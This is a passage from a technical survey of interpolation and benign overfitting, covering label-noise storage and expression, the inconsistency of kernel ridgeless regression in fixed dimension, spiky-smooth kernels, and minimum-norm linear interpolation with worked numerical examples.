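These regions cover a vanishing share of the inputs, but the second of the two Belkin papers proves that if every label has some chance of being wrong, then with enough data every input lies arbitrarily close to one that the model misclassifies. If the range from 0 to 1 is divided into a thousand equal pieces and 100,000 samples are spread evenly across it, each piece contains about 100 training inputs. If 10 percent of labels are wrong, the chance that all 100 labels in a given piece are correct is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 percent. So almost every piece contains at least one input on which an interpolator is wrong, and with a larger sample the same is true of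 smaller pieces.

Belkin and colleagues suggest this as a possible mechanism for adversarial examples, which are small, deliberate changes to an input that make a neural network misclassify it. Their theorem is consistent with the observation that random sampling rarely finds such examples but a targeted search finds them easily. It doesn't establish that adversarial examples in real networks come from mislabelled training data.

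### Storing noise and expressing it

Good interpolators differ from bad ones in how little of the noise in their training labels affects predictions elsewhere. Nikolaou defined two quantities to capture this, storage and expression, and measured them on the classification task described earlier.

Storage is the information about the training labels that the trained model contains beyond what the training inputs reveal. Anyone with an interpolator and its training inputs can recover every label by running the model. The information stored by any interpolator, however well it predicts new data, therefore equals the full uncertainty of the labels given the inputs. In this task, that is 0.595 bits per example, or about 2,437 bits for 4,096 examples.

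Expression concerns new inputs. Imagine retraining a learning rule many times, each time on a fresh sample, and recording its prediction at one fixed input. With two classes, let π be the probability that the prediction differs from the rule's most frequent one. The expressed information is the entropy of the prediction,

V = −π log₂ π − (1 − π) log₂(1 − π)

This is 0 bits if every sample leads to the same prediction and 1 bit if the two classes are equally frequent.

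Nikolaou constructed a rule called memorize-and-smooth to show that a rule can store all the noise in its training data while letting almost none of it affect predictions on new inputs. Memorize-and-smooth keeps the training sample as a look-up table. For an input in the table, it returns the recorded label, right or wrong. For any other input, it predicts the majority label among the training examples with the same value of the informative feature. With 4,096 examples, about 512 share each value, so a few wrong labels don't change the majority.

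The measured excess risk of 0.001 is about what the construction implies. The informative feature has eight values and the sixteen irrelevant ones have two each, so there are 2¹⁹ = 524,288 possible inputs, and the table covers at most 0.8 percent of them. Copying a noisy label adds 0.10 to the error on average at those inputs and nothing at the rest, or roughly 0.0008 overall. Nikolaou proved that the rule converges if the number of irrelevant features grows fast enough with the sample size that inputs almost never repeat. The rule is given the relevant feature in advance, so it shows that an interpolator can converge but is not a method for learning from data when that feature is unknown.

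Nikolaou's main theorem bounds the excess risk from both sides using V. For two classes the relation is exact. The margin at an input is the gap between the two class probabilities, which is 0.6 for a flip probability of 0.2. The excess risk is the margin times π where the rule's most frequent prediction is correct, and the margin times 1 − π, which is at least half the margin, where that prediction is wrong. Since π is never more than V/2, the excess risk in the first case is at most half the margin times V, so it must be small when V is small. V also determines π, so this excess risk must be large when V is large.

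The table compares the measured excess risks with the range that follows from the average V. The range is approximate because it uses the average margin of 0.7 and assumes that the most frequent prediction is correct. In this experiment, cases where that prediction was wrong affected the result by at most 0.0004.

| Learning rule, 4,096 examples | Expressed information V (bits) | Approximate range for the excess risk | Measured excess risk |
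|---|---|---|---|
| Memorize-and-smooth | 0.007 | 0.0004 to 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.004 to 0.016 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 0.06 to 0.14 | 0.064 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.642 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.125 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.660 | 0.12 to 0.23 | 0.131 |

All five rules store nearly the same labels. Their training error of 0.001 is about what you would expect from the few inputs that appear twice with conflicting labels.

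Another experiment in the same paper increased the sample size from 256 to 4,096. The expressed information of memorize-and-smooth and of the random forest fell towards zero, while that of the nearest-neighbour rule and the decision tree stayed near the label noise of 0.595 bits. These results suggest that the random forest would converge on this one artificial task, but three sample sizes don't prove it.

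Low expression alone is not enough for convergence. A rule that predicts the same class for every new input has zero expression, but it is wrong wherever the other class is more likely. Nikolaou proves that a rule is consistent exactly when its expression vanishes and its most frequent prediction becomes correct almost everywhere, provided no input has tied classes. The inverse-distance rule can fail either condition. With β above d, the nearest few labels dominate, so the prediction keeps changing with the sample. In the two-group example with β below d, the rule makes nearly the same wrong prediction on every sample, so its expression is close to zero while its error stays at 10 percent.

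## Do smooth interpolators converge when the number of features is fixed?

The interpolating rules that converge give each label unbounded weight near its own input. Kernel methods instead choose the smoothest function through the labels, by some measure of smoothness, and this generally prevents convergence in fixed dimension. A smooth function that reaches a wrong label takes some distance to return to the true value, and that distance shrinks only as fast as the gaps between training inputs.

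### The smoothest function through the data

A kernel k(x, x′) scores the similarity of two inputs. The Laplace kernel is exp(−‖x − x′‖/w), where w is its width. It equals 1 when the inputs coincide, 0.37 when they are a distance w apart and 0.05 at a distance of 3w. Kernel regression predicts a weighted sum of these scores:

f(x) = a₁k(x, x₁) + … + aₙk(x, xₙ)

Fitting the data exactly requires solving n equations, one per label, for the n coefficients. For the usual kernels, there is exactly one solution if no two training inputs are the same. This method is called ridgeless regression because it omits the ridge penalty that normally keeps the function smooth.

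Every kernel has its own norm, which measures the size of the functions it can build. The ridgeless solution is the interpolator with the smallest norm. For the Laplace kernel with one feature, the squared norm is proportional to

∫ f(x)² dx + w² ∫ f′(x)² dx

The first integral measures how large the function is, and the second how steep. If w is large, steepness matters most, and the solution runs almost straight from one label to the next. If w is small, size matters most, and the solution drops towards zero between labels. In the four-point example, the labels at inputs 2 and 3 are 3 and 5, and the true value at 2.5 is 5. The prediction there is almost exactly 4 for w = 10, 3.55 for w = 1 and 0.05 for w = 0.1.

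A Sobolev norm extends this idea to higher derivatives. The norm of order s adds up the squares of the function and of all its derivatives up to order s, so a function that bends sharply has a large norm. A definition based on the Fourier transform allows fractional orders. With d features, the Laplace kernel corresponds to order (d + 1)/2.

These norms penalise narrow spikes. In a spike of height 1 and width δ, the derivatives of order s are about δ^(−s). Squaring them and multiplying by the spike's volume, δ^d, gives a squared norm of about δ^(d − 2s). With three features and the Laplace kernel, s is 2 and the squared norm is about 1/δ, so a spike ten times narrower has a squared norm about ten times larger. The order s must be above d/2, because otherwise the norm would not grow as a spike narrowed and would not control the function's value at any point.

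### No kernel width works

A calculation with one feature shows the difficulty. Suppose the training inputs are evenly spaced and so close together that the true function barely changes between neighbours, and let r be the gap divided by the kernel width. A fraction t of the way across a gap, the ridgeless Laplace prediction weights the left label by sinh(r(1 − t))/sinh(r) and the right label by sinh(rt)/sinh(r). The prediction therefore contains noise from both labels, and because the weights add up to less than 1, it is also too close to zero. The table gives both errors averaged over the gap, for σ² = 1 and a true function with mean square 1.

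| Kernel width | Error from noise | Error from shrinking towards zero | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gaps | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 gap | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| half a gap | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| a fifth of a gap | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| a tenth of a gap | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The excess risk in the table depends on the sample size only through the ratio of the kernel's width to the gaps between data points. If the width stays fixed as the data grow, the gaps shrink and the excess risk tends to 2/3, as when straight lines join the points. If the width shrinks in proportion to the gaps, the excess risk stays constant, at about 0.5 for the best ratio. A very narrow kernel would converge only if the true function were zero everywhere, so the theorems below exclude that case.

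Rakhlin and Zhai (2018) proved the first general result of this kind in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*. They assumed an odd number of features, noise of +1 or −1, a smooth true function, and inputs whose density lies between two positive constants on a ball. With probability at least 1 − O(1/√n), the excess risk stays above a positive constant for all kernel widths simultaneously, so even a width chosen using the data doesn't make the interpolator converge to the truth.

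The proof covers every kernel width by treating wide and narrow kernels separately. If the kernel is at least about as wide as the typical distance between neighbours, n^(−1/d), the bound on the norm prevents the function from moving quickly away from a wrong label. If the kernel is much narrower, the fitted function is too small overall. Its root mean square over the region is at most √(2/3), or 82 percent, of the true function's, so the mean squared error is at least 3 percent of the true function's mean square.

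Buchholz (2022), in *Kernel interpolation in Sobolev spaces is not consistent in low dimensions*, extended the result to even numbers of features, Gaussian noise and all Sobolev kernels of order between d/2 and 3d/4, where d is the number of features. With three features, the range is 1.5 to 2.25, which includes the order of the Laplace kernel. With two features, the upper limit is 1.5, exactly the order of the Laplace kernel, so the theorem does not cover that kernel.

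Buchholz conjectured that smoother kernels fail too, and explained why the proof does not cover them. Among a thousand inputs in a three-dimensional region of unit size, neighbours are typically about 0.1 apart, but the closest pair is only about 0.01 apart. If that pair has different labels, the function must be very steep between them. For orders above d, this single pair contributes more to the norm than all the other points combined, so a large norm implies nothing about how the function behaves around a typical point.

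Evenly spaced training inputs avoid the problem of close pairs. *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* uses such a grid and lets new inputs fall anywhere. Its theorems also cover the Gaussian kernel, which is smoother than any Sobolev kernel. As in the table, the error has an approximation part and a noise part, and no kernel width makes both vanish. The Gaussian and Laplace kernels both fail, but to different degrees. *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum* (2024) finds catastrophic overfitting for the Gaussian kernel but not for the Laplace kernel, and traces the difference to the kernels' eigenvalues, which the next section explains.

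A related theorem by Li, Zhang and Lin covers a broad class of kernels but has a weaker conclusion. Yang (2025), in *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation*, restates it as a lower bound on the excess risk of order n^(−ε) for any ε > 0. With ε = 0.01 and a million samples, n^(−ε) is 0.87. The theorem rules out convergence at the rate of any negative power of n, but it would allow a rate as slow as the σ²/ln n of the Hilbert rule. Yang also removed one of the theorem's conditions and showed that if the error also counts derivatives of the difference between the model and the true function, even to a small fractional order, it grows without limit as the sample grows.

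### Stopping short of an exact fit

In practice, training usually ends before the error on the training data reaches exactly zero. Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, therefore asked whether a model that fits only part of the noise can converge. Their Theorem 1 makes the same assumptions as Buchholz about the data and the order of the kernel, and it applies to every function f that the kernel can build and that meets two conditions:

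- The training error of f is at most (1 − c_fit)σ², where c_fit is a fixed fraction above 0 and at most 1.
- The norm of f is at most C_norm times the norm of the minimum-norm interpolator, where C_norm is a fixed constant.

Then there is a constant c > 0 such that, for all large enough samples and with probability 1 − O(1/n), every such function has an excess risk of at least cσ². The constant depends on c_fit, C_norm and the problem, but not on the sample size.

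Under the first condition, f must differ from the true function at the training inputs. Let σ² = 1 and let f have a training error of 0.9. The true function has a training error of about 1, so by the triangle inequality, the root-mean-square distance between the two functions at the training inputs is at least 1 − √0.9, or about 0.05. Any constant fraction of the total noise is spread over a number of points proportional to n, so f differs from the true function by at least a fixed amount at a fixed fraction of the training inputs.

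Under the second condition, these differences cause error at new inputs. Because the norm is limited, f can't return to the true value immediately, so it stays wrong over a region of volume about 1/n around each of these points. The number of regions is proportional to n, so together they cover a constant share of the inputs. This argument fails for very narrow kernels, but the minimum-norm interpolator is then close to zero between the training points, as in the bottom rows of the table.

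Haas and colleagues also proved that standard training always meets the second condition. At every stage of gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) and for every strength of ridge penalty, the norm of the solution is at most that of the minimum-norm interpolator. So only the first condition can fail. A model whose training stops at an error of 0.9σ² is inconsistent, like one trained to zero error, although its remaining error may be smaller. For a model to converge to the truth, its training error has to approach σ², the training error of the true function.

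### Why tuned regularization works

Ridge regression minimises the training error plus λ times the squared norm. The penalty λ keeps the norm small, and a function with a small norm can't fit much noise. Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, proved a bound that makes this precise. If an estimator's root-mean-square norm is at most B, its expected training error is at least

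σ² − 2Bσ√(κ/n)

where κ is the largest value of k(x, x), which is 1 for the Laplace kernel as defined above. For σ² = 0.25 and 10,000 samples, fitting half of the noise requires B to be at least 12.5. For a million samples it has to be at least 125. The norm of the true function, if it is finite, does not change with the sample size. An estimator that fits a fixed share of the noise therefore has to become ever larger than the function it estimates.

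The penalty has to be neither too strong nor too weak. With three features, the Laplace kernel and a true function of norm 1, the error from smoothing is at most about λ. The error from noise is about σ²N/n, where N = λ^(−3/4) is roughly the number of independent patterns that the penalty leaves free to follow the data. With 10,000 samples and σ² = 1, ignoring constants, this gives:

| Penalty λ | Free patterns N | Error from smoothing | Error from noise |
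|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.0006 |
| 0.005 | 52 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| 0.000005 | 10,000 | almost 0 | 1 |

When λ is about n^(−4/7), the two errors balance and both go to zero as the data grow. The last row has as many free patterns as samples, so each prediction in effect relies on one label.

*Generalization Error Curves for Analytic Spectral Algorithms under Power-law Decay* (Li, Gan and colleagues, 2024) proved that this U-shaped curve is the actual error for a large class of kernels, not just an upper bound, and that its lowest point achieves the best possible rate. The result also covers gradient descent, where stopping early has the same effect as a ridge penalty. When the regularization is too weak, the error stays nearly constant. Haas and colleagues showed that, for a class of kernels on the sphere with any Sobolev order s above d/2, the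 expected excess risk is at least a constant times σ² if the ridge penalty λ is below a constant times n^(−2s/d). Cross-validation, which picks the penalty that predicts best on held-out data, avoids this range and achieves the optimal rate, but the resulting model does not interpolate.

### Any interpolator with a nearly minimal norm

The theorem of Karhadkar and colleagues covers every function that fits the data exactly and whose Sobolev norm is at most γ times the smallest possible, whatever algorithm produced it. The theorem does not involve a kernel, so the norm can raise derivatives to any power p ≥ 1 instead of only squaring them. The noise can vary between inputs, and the loss need not be the squared error.

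Let k be the highest derivative that the norm includes. Theorem 3.7 requires k to be between d/p and 1.5d/p. For large enough samples, with high probability, every such interpolator has an excess risk of at least

C · γ^(−pd/(kp − d))

where C does not depend on the sample size. For p = 2, the smoothness range is the same as Buchholz's. With three features it allows k = 2. With two features, k would have to lie between 1 and 1.5, and no whole number does.

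The proof has three steps.

1. **Bump functions.** Place a smooth bump over each training input, as high as its label and narrow enough that no two bumps overlap. Their sum fits every label. Its norm, raised to the power p, is at most of order n^(kp/d), so the smallest possible norm is no larger. The limit k < 1.5d/p ensures that a few very close pairs of inputs do not dominate this sum.
2. **Noisy points with room around them.** With high probability, a fixed fraction of the training points have labels clearly worse than the best prediction and are also at least a constant times n^(−1/d) from their nearest neighbour.
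3. **Error around those points.** A Sobolev inequality limits how far a function can move within a small ball, given its norm in that ball. The balls around different points don't overlap, so their norms add up to at most the total, and most balls contain only a small part of it. Around most of the noisy points, the interpolator therefore stays close to the wrong label throughout a ball with a volume of about 1/n.

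The sample size cancels out in the third step. With d = 3, k = 2 and p = 2, a million samples give a total squared norm of about 10⁸, or 100 per ball. Within a distance r of a sample, the squared change in the function is at most about 100r. At r = 0.001, a tenth of the typical gap between samples, the function changes by at most 0.32. A million balls of that radius cover 0.4 percent of a region of unit volume. With a thousand samples, the squared norm per ball is 10 and the gap is 0.1, so at r = 0.01 the function again changes by at most 0.32 and the balls again cover 0.4 percent.

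The lower bound falls quickly as γ grows. In this example the exponent is −6, so the bound is 64 times smaller for an interpolator with twice the minimum norm and a million times smaller for one with ten times the minimum norm. The bound falls this fast because narrowing the spikes adds little to the norm. If spikes cover a fraction v of the inputs, the norm is about v^(−1/6) times the minimum, so covering only a thousandth of the inputs takes about three times the minimum norm. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out convergence for an interpolator whose norm grows faster than the minimum.

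### Adding a spike to the kernel

Haas and colleagues built such an interpolator by changing the kernel. Their "spiky-smooth" kernel is the sum of an ordinary smooth kernel and a second kernel that is short and very narrow. The narrow kernel is almost zero between any two different training inputs, so it only adds a constant, r, to the similarity of each training input with itself. *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* contains a special case of the same idea.

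Ridge regression makes the same change to the equations, so the two methods have almost identical coefficients. At the i-th training input, the smooth part predicts yᵢ − r·aᵢ, as ridge regression does, and the spike adds the remaining r·aᵢ. If ridge regression predicts 4.2 where the label is 3, the spike has a height of −1.2. At a typical new input every spike is almost zero, so the prediction is almost the same as ridge regression's. The combined function fits every label and converges if ridge regression with that penalty does.

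Theorem 8 in the paper proves consistency for a wide class of distributions with a fixed number of features. The spikes must narrow slightly faster than n^(−2/d), while neighbours are typically n^(−1/d) apart. For 10,000 samples and two features, the spikes are 0.0001 wide and the gaps are 0.01, before a logarithmic factor that makes the spikes about 20 times narrower. With ten features, the corresponding figures are 0.16 and 0.4, so the spikes can be much wider relative to the gaps. With suitable choices, the excess risk falls at the best possible rate up to a factor of log² n.

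The spiky-smooth kernel can represent the same functions as a suitable ordinary kernel, but it gives narrow spikes a small norm. The solution is still a minimum-norm interpolator under the new kernel. Its norm in any fixed Sobolev space, however, grows faster than the minimum among interpolators, which violates the second condition of Theorem 1. Preferring a small norm is therefore compatible with convergence in fixed dimension if the norm changes with the sample size.

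The same method works for very wide neural networks, whose training resembles kernel regression with a kernel determined by the activation function (the function each unit applies to its input). Haas and colleagues proved that the kernels of standard infinitely wide networks with the ReLU activation, max(0, u), overfit inconsistently. They then added a small, rapid oscillation to the activation, making it max(0, u) + 0.014 sin(100u + π/4).

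In a small experiment, they trained networks with 20,000 hidden units on 15 noisy points from a circle. The ReLU network fitted the noise and predicted poorly, while the network with the wiggle fitted the noise with sharp spikes and came close to the best possible error. When they removed the wiggle after training, the remaining ReLU part was a smooth estimate of the true function. An experiment with 15 points is too small to establish convergence, and the consistency theorem applies to the kernels, not to networks of finite width.

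Park and colleagues obtained the spikes without changing the activation function, by initialising most of the units so that each responds only within a tiny region of the input space. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere and labels within a fixed range, they proved that such a network, with finite width, fits every label and converges. In their simulation of the corresponding kernel, with three features and a noise variance of 1/16, the mean excess risk fell from 0.143σ² with 250 samples to 0.0055σ² with 4,000. The regions have to shrink as the sample grows, and it is not known whether training from an ordinary initialisation can produce such localised units.

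### What the lower bounds assume

The theorems of Rakhlin and Zhai, Buchholz, Haas and colleagues, and Karhadkar and colleagues all require noise throughout the input space and an input density that stays between two positive constants. Data that lie near a curved surface inside a larger space, as images may, don't meet the second requirement, although the results for kernels on a sphere cover one such surface.

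All of these theorems also limit the norm, explicitly or through the choice of kernel. They do not cover the inverse-distance rules from the previous section, whose weights are unbounded, or kernels whose shape changes with the sample size. They cover a neural network only if it behaves like one of these kernels or ends up with a nearly minimal Sobolev norm, which depends on its training.

None of the theorems gives a useful value for the remaining error. The constant c in Theorem 1, for example, is positive but can be tiny, and Haas and colleagues note that for some sequences of kernels it may decrease as the number of features grows. That would match straight-line interpolation, whose limiting excess risk is at most 2σ²/(d + 2). A kernel method that is inconsistent in theory may therefore predict well on a data set with many features.

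These results are also about regression. A classifier only has to get the class right, so predicting 0.7 when the true value is 0.9 is an error in regression but gives the same class. Haas and colleagues, citing earlier work, describe benign overfitting as more widespread in binary classification than in regression. Karhadkar and colleagues leave classification losses to future work. They also leave open what happens when the number of features is neither fixed nor far larger than the sample size.

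## Does having many more parameters than samples make the noise harmless?

The lower bounds for smooth interpolators apply when the number of features is fixed. In linear regression, we can work out what changes when that number grows with the sample, because the error has an exact formula. Extra features dilute the noise, but they also dilute the signal unless the true function depends on a few directions in which the inputs vary much more than in the others.

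### The smallest coefficients that fit

In linear regression the label is a weighted sum of d features plus noise, y = β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d + ε, and the task is to estimate the coefficients β. When d is larger than the number of samples n, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly. Suppose the only training example has features (1, 2) and label 5. The coefficients (5, 0), (0, 2.5) and (1, 2) all fit it. Their sums of squares are 25, 6.25 and 5, and 5 is the smallest sum any exact fit can have.

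The interpolator with the smallest sum of squares is the minimum-norm interpolator for the ordinary Euclidean norm, written ℓ2. If the rows of a matrix X hold the n training inputs, it is

β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

The minimum-norm interpolator is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Ridgeless kernel regression is the same method with a kernel in place of the inner products in XXᵀ. Gradient descent that starts with all coefficients at zero also ends at the minimum-norm interpolator, so people often use it without deliberately choosing it.

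### Equally strong features

Suppose the features are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Let γ = d/n be the number of features per sample, and let r² be the sum of the squared true coefficients, which measures the strength of the signal. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, proved that when n and d grow together with γ above 1, the excess risk tends to

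σ²/(γ − 1) + r²(1 − 1/γ)

The term with σ² comes from the noise that the model copies, and the term with r² from the signal that it loses.

An input with d such features has a squared length of about d. To change the prediction at one training input by ε, the coefficients have to move by ε/d times that input, a move with squared length ε²/d. When d is much larger than n, the training inputs are almost perpendicular to each other, so the squared lengths of the n moves add up to about nσ²/d, or σ²/γ. The exact term is a little larger because the inputs are not quite perpendicular.

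The model loses signal because its coefficients are a weighted sum of the n training inputs, which span at most n of the d dimensions. On average, n random directions capture a fraction n/d of the squared length of the true coefficients. The model loses the remaining 1 − 1/γ even when the labels contain no noise.

The table uses σ² = 1 and r² = 4. A model that always predicts zero has an excess risk of 4.

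| Features per sample, γ | Copied noise | Lost signal | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | 0.36 | 10.36 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 3.6 | 3.71 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 3.96 | 3.97 |

With ten features per sample, the noise term is a ninth of its size with two, but the model loses 90 percent of the signal instead of half. With a hundred features per sample, the noise does almost no damage because the model's predictions are all close to zero.

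With fewer features than samples, ordinary least squares loses no signal and has an excess risk of σ²γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the number of features per sample. This is 0.11σ² for ten samples per feature, and it goes to infinity as γ approaches 1. The error therefore rises to a peak where the model can only just fit the data and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Despite this second descent, Hastie and colleagues show that when the features are equally strong and the model includes all the relevant ones, the error is always lowest with fewer features than samples, so interpolation is not the better choice. The lowest error can occur with more features than samples if the model leaves out some of the features that determine the label, because adding features then also recovers missing signal.

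### The least that any interpolator pays

A different interpolator might keep more of the signal, but fitting the noise adds some test error to every interpolator. Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019), in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, calculated the minimum by imagining someone who knows the true coefficients and picks the exact fit with the lowest test error. The difference between the chosen coefficients and the true ones must still reproduce the noise at every training input, so the problem reduces to fitting pure noise with the least test error.

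For normally distributed features, Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, give the expected excess risk of this ideal interpolator:

σ²n/(d − 1 − n)

The formula holds for any covariance of the features. With 10,000 patient records, the minimum is about σ² with 20,000 measurements per patient, 0.11σ² with 100,000 and 0.01σ² with a million.

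If the number of measurements grows only in proportion to the number of records, the minimum stays constant, so no linear interpolator is consistent, whatever its norm or training algorithm. Muthukumar and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same order, σ²n/d, for a wider class of features whose extreme values are about as rare as those of a normal distribution. For another class of features, including sines and cosines of random inputs, their bound is smaller by a factor of ln n.

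The extra error comes from interpolating, not from the number of features. The lasso is a regression method that penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Zhou and colleagues point out that when only a few features matter, the lasso is consistent even if the number of features grows in proportion to the sample. It achieves this by not fitting the noise.

For large samples, the minimum σ²n/(d − n) equals the noise term σ²/(γ − 1) that Hastie and colleagues found for equally strong features. In that setting, fitting the noise already adds as little error as possible to the minimum-norm interpolator, and its predictions are poor because it loses signal.

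### A few strong directions and many weak ones

Zhou and colleagues work through a case in which the interpolator keeps the signal. The label depends on a few strong features, each with variance 1. They also include a very large number of weak "junk" features, which are irrelevant to the label and whose variances add up to T.

With 10,000 samples, 10 strong features and 10 million weak features of variance 0.00001 each, T is 100. The weak parts of any two training inputs are nearly perpendicular, and each has a squared length of about 100, so the weak features add roughly 100 to every diagonal entry of XXᵀ and almost nothing elsewhere. Ridge regression on the ten strong features, with a penalty of 100 times the sum of the squared coefficients, adds exactly 100 to each diagonal entry and nothing elsewhere. The narrow spikes in the previous section's spiky-smooth kernel also add to the diagonal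 and almost nothing elsewhere.

The excess risk has three parts:

- The built-in penalty shrinks each strong coefficient by a factor of 10,000/10,100, or about 1 percent. This costs 0.0001r².
- Estimating ten coefficients from 10,000 noisy labels costs about 10σ²/10,000, or 0.001σ².
- The weak features absorb the rest of the noise. At a new input, the noise absorbed at one training input contributes about σ²/10,000,000 to the squared error, because the weak part of the new input is nearly perpendicular to that of the training input. For all 10,000 training inputs, the total is 0.001σ².

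The total is about 0.002σ² + 0.0001r². The model reproduces every noisy label, but it predicts almost as well on new inputs as a well-regularised model with ten features.

Having many more parameters than samples makes the noise harmless only if the weak features are numerous enough and weak enough. The next table shows the effect of changing each property separately, still with 10,000 samples and ten strong features.

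| Number of weak features | Total variance T | Noise through strong features | Noise through weak features | Share of signal variance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100 | 0.001σ² | 0.001σ² | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.001σ² | 0.11σ² | 0.01% |
| 10 million | 1 million | almost 0 | 0.001σ² | 98% |

With too few weak features, the noise is not spread across enough of them to be harmless. If the weak features have too much total variance, they act as a very large ridge penalty and shrink the strong coefficients to about 1 percent of their true size.

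### The general theorem

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, turned this picture into a general condition on how much the inputs vary in each direction. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal directions. Two effective ranks measure how many directions there are beyond the first k, counting unequal ones only in part:

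r_k = (sum of λᵢ for i > k) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (sum of λᵢ for i > k)² / (sum of λᵢ² for i > k)

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal their number. If a few of them dominate, both ranks are small. Now let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant. The theorem treats the first k* directions as strong ones, along which the model estimates the signal, and the others as weak ones, which absorb the noise. The contribution of the noise to the excess risk is, up to constant factors,

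σ² (k*/n + n/R_{k*})

This is both an upper and a lower bound. If k* exceeds a certain constant fraction of n, the expected excess risk stays above a constant times σ². For the signal, the theorem gives an upper bound of order r²λ₁√(r₀/n) when r₀ is smaller than n. Overfitting is therefore benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all go to zero.

In the first row of the table, r₀ is 110. The rank r_k stays below the threshold until all ten strong directions are removed, and then both ranks jump to 10 million, so k* = 10. Both k*/n and n/R_{k*} are 0.001, as in the direct calculation. In the second row, R_{k*} is only 100,000, so n/R_{k*} is 0.1. In the third, r₀ is about a million, a hundred times the sample size, so the signal term is large.

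The theorem's bound is much looser for the signal than for the noise. In the first row, the signal bound is about 0.1r², before the unknown constant, while the true loss is 0.0001r². The theorem also assumes that the inputs' components along the principal directions are independent, with no heavy tails. The features of a kernel method do not satisfy this assumption, because they are all functions of the same few inputs. Bartlett and colleagues say that, for the same reason, the theorem does not apply directly to neural networks, even very wide ones that behave like linear models.

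The strength of the strong directions matters too. Li and Sonthalia (2025), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, took many features of variance 1 and gave one direction an extra variance s. Suppose there are c features per sample and the label depends only on the strong direction, with a coefficient of 1. Their formula for the lost signal then simplifies to

(1 − 1/c) · c²(1 + s)/(s + c)²

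For c = 100, this is 1.9 at s = 1, 25 at s = 100, 0.97 at s = 10,000 and 0.01 at s = 1,000,000. A stronger direction thus first increases the error and then reduces it. Li and Sonthalia classify the middle range as catastrophic, because the excess risk there grows without limit as c does. Label noise does not cause this, since it contributes only σ²/99 at c = 100. The increase is also partly due to scale, because a stronger direction makes the labels vary more. The share of the signal's variance that the model loses falls steadily, from 97 percent at s = 1 to 25 percent at s = 100.

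### If the problem stays the same as the data grow

These results require the number of weak features to grow faster than the number of samples. The conclusion changes if the number of measurements per patient is fixed. With 10 strong and 10 million weak features, the lower limit on the excess risk of every interpolator is 0.001σ² at 10,000 samples, 0.01σ² at 100,000, 0.11σ² at a million and σ² at 5 million. Collecting data from more patients makes even the best interpolator worse. Beyond 10,000,010 samples, no linear model can fit noisy labels exactly.

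For a fixed problem with infinitely many features, Bartlett and colleagues found that when the eigenvalues have the form k^(−α) ln^(−β)(k + 1), overfitting is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1. If α is below 1, the eigenvalues sum to infinity, and if α is above 1, they fall too quickly to leave enough weak directions. Even in the benign case, the effective ranks give k*/n and n/R_{k*} of order 1/ln n, so the effect of the noise disappears about as slowly as under the inverse-distance rule. Benign overfitting is much less fragile when the dimension grows. The eigenvalues can then fall exponentially, provided that every direction also has a small extra variance, the number of directions grows faster than n, and the extra variances add up to a total that is much less than n but not exponentially small.

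Mallinar and colleagues worked out what happens to the fixed problems that are not benign. Their formula for the limiting error of kernel regression gives each eigenvalue a learnability between 0 and 1,

Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ)

Without a ridge penalty, κ takes the value at which the learnabilities add up to n. The model in effect has n units of capacity to distribute among infinitely many patterns. Noise then contributes n/(n − ΣLᵢ²) times the Bayes risk to the test error. This factor is close to 1 if the model spreads its capacity so thinly that every Lᵢ is close to zero, and infinite if it learns n patterns completely and nothing else.

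For eigenvalues i^(−α) with α > 1, replacing the sums with integrals gives ΣLᵢ² = (1 − 1/α)n, so the factor is α. The total error therefore tends to ασ², and the excess risk to (α − 1)σ².

| How the eigenvalues fall | Limiting excess risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| i^(−1) log^(−α) i, with α > 1 | 0 | no well-known kernel in fixed dimension, as of 2022 |
| i^(−α), with α > 1 | (α − 1)σ² | Laplace kernel with d features: σ²/d |
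| i^(−log i) or faster | infinite | Gaussian kernel |

This matches the fixed-dimension theorems, which rule out consistency for the Laplace kernel, and also gives a number. But the derivation is approximate: it uses a method from statistical physics that treats the patterns as independent Gaussian variables, and Mallinar and colleagues call it nonrigorous.

The formula overestimates the error in one case where the exact value is known. With one feature and a fixed kernel width, the total error of the ridgeless Laplace kernel tends to 5σ²/3, as it does for straight-line interpolation. The formula gives α = 2 and a total error of 2σ², so it correctly predicts tempered overfitting but puts the excess risk at σ² instead of 2σ²/3, which is 50 percent too high. This is probably because with one feature the patterns are waves in a single variable, which are far from independent. When Mallinar and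 colleagues simulated independent Gaussian patterns, the error at about a thousand samples was close to ασ² for a range of α.

A method's error in the limit of infinite data can also be a poor guide to its error on moderate samples. In simulations of the Gaussian kernel, adding features lowered the error at a given sample size and made it start diverging only at larger sample sizes. A method whose error diverges in the limit can therefore look harmless on any data set that someone is likely to collect.

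### Other ways to measure size

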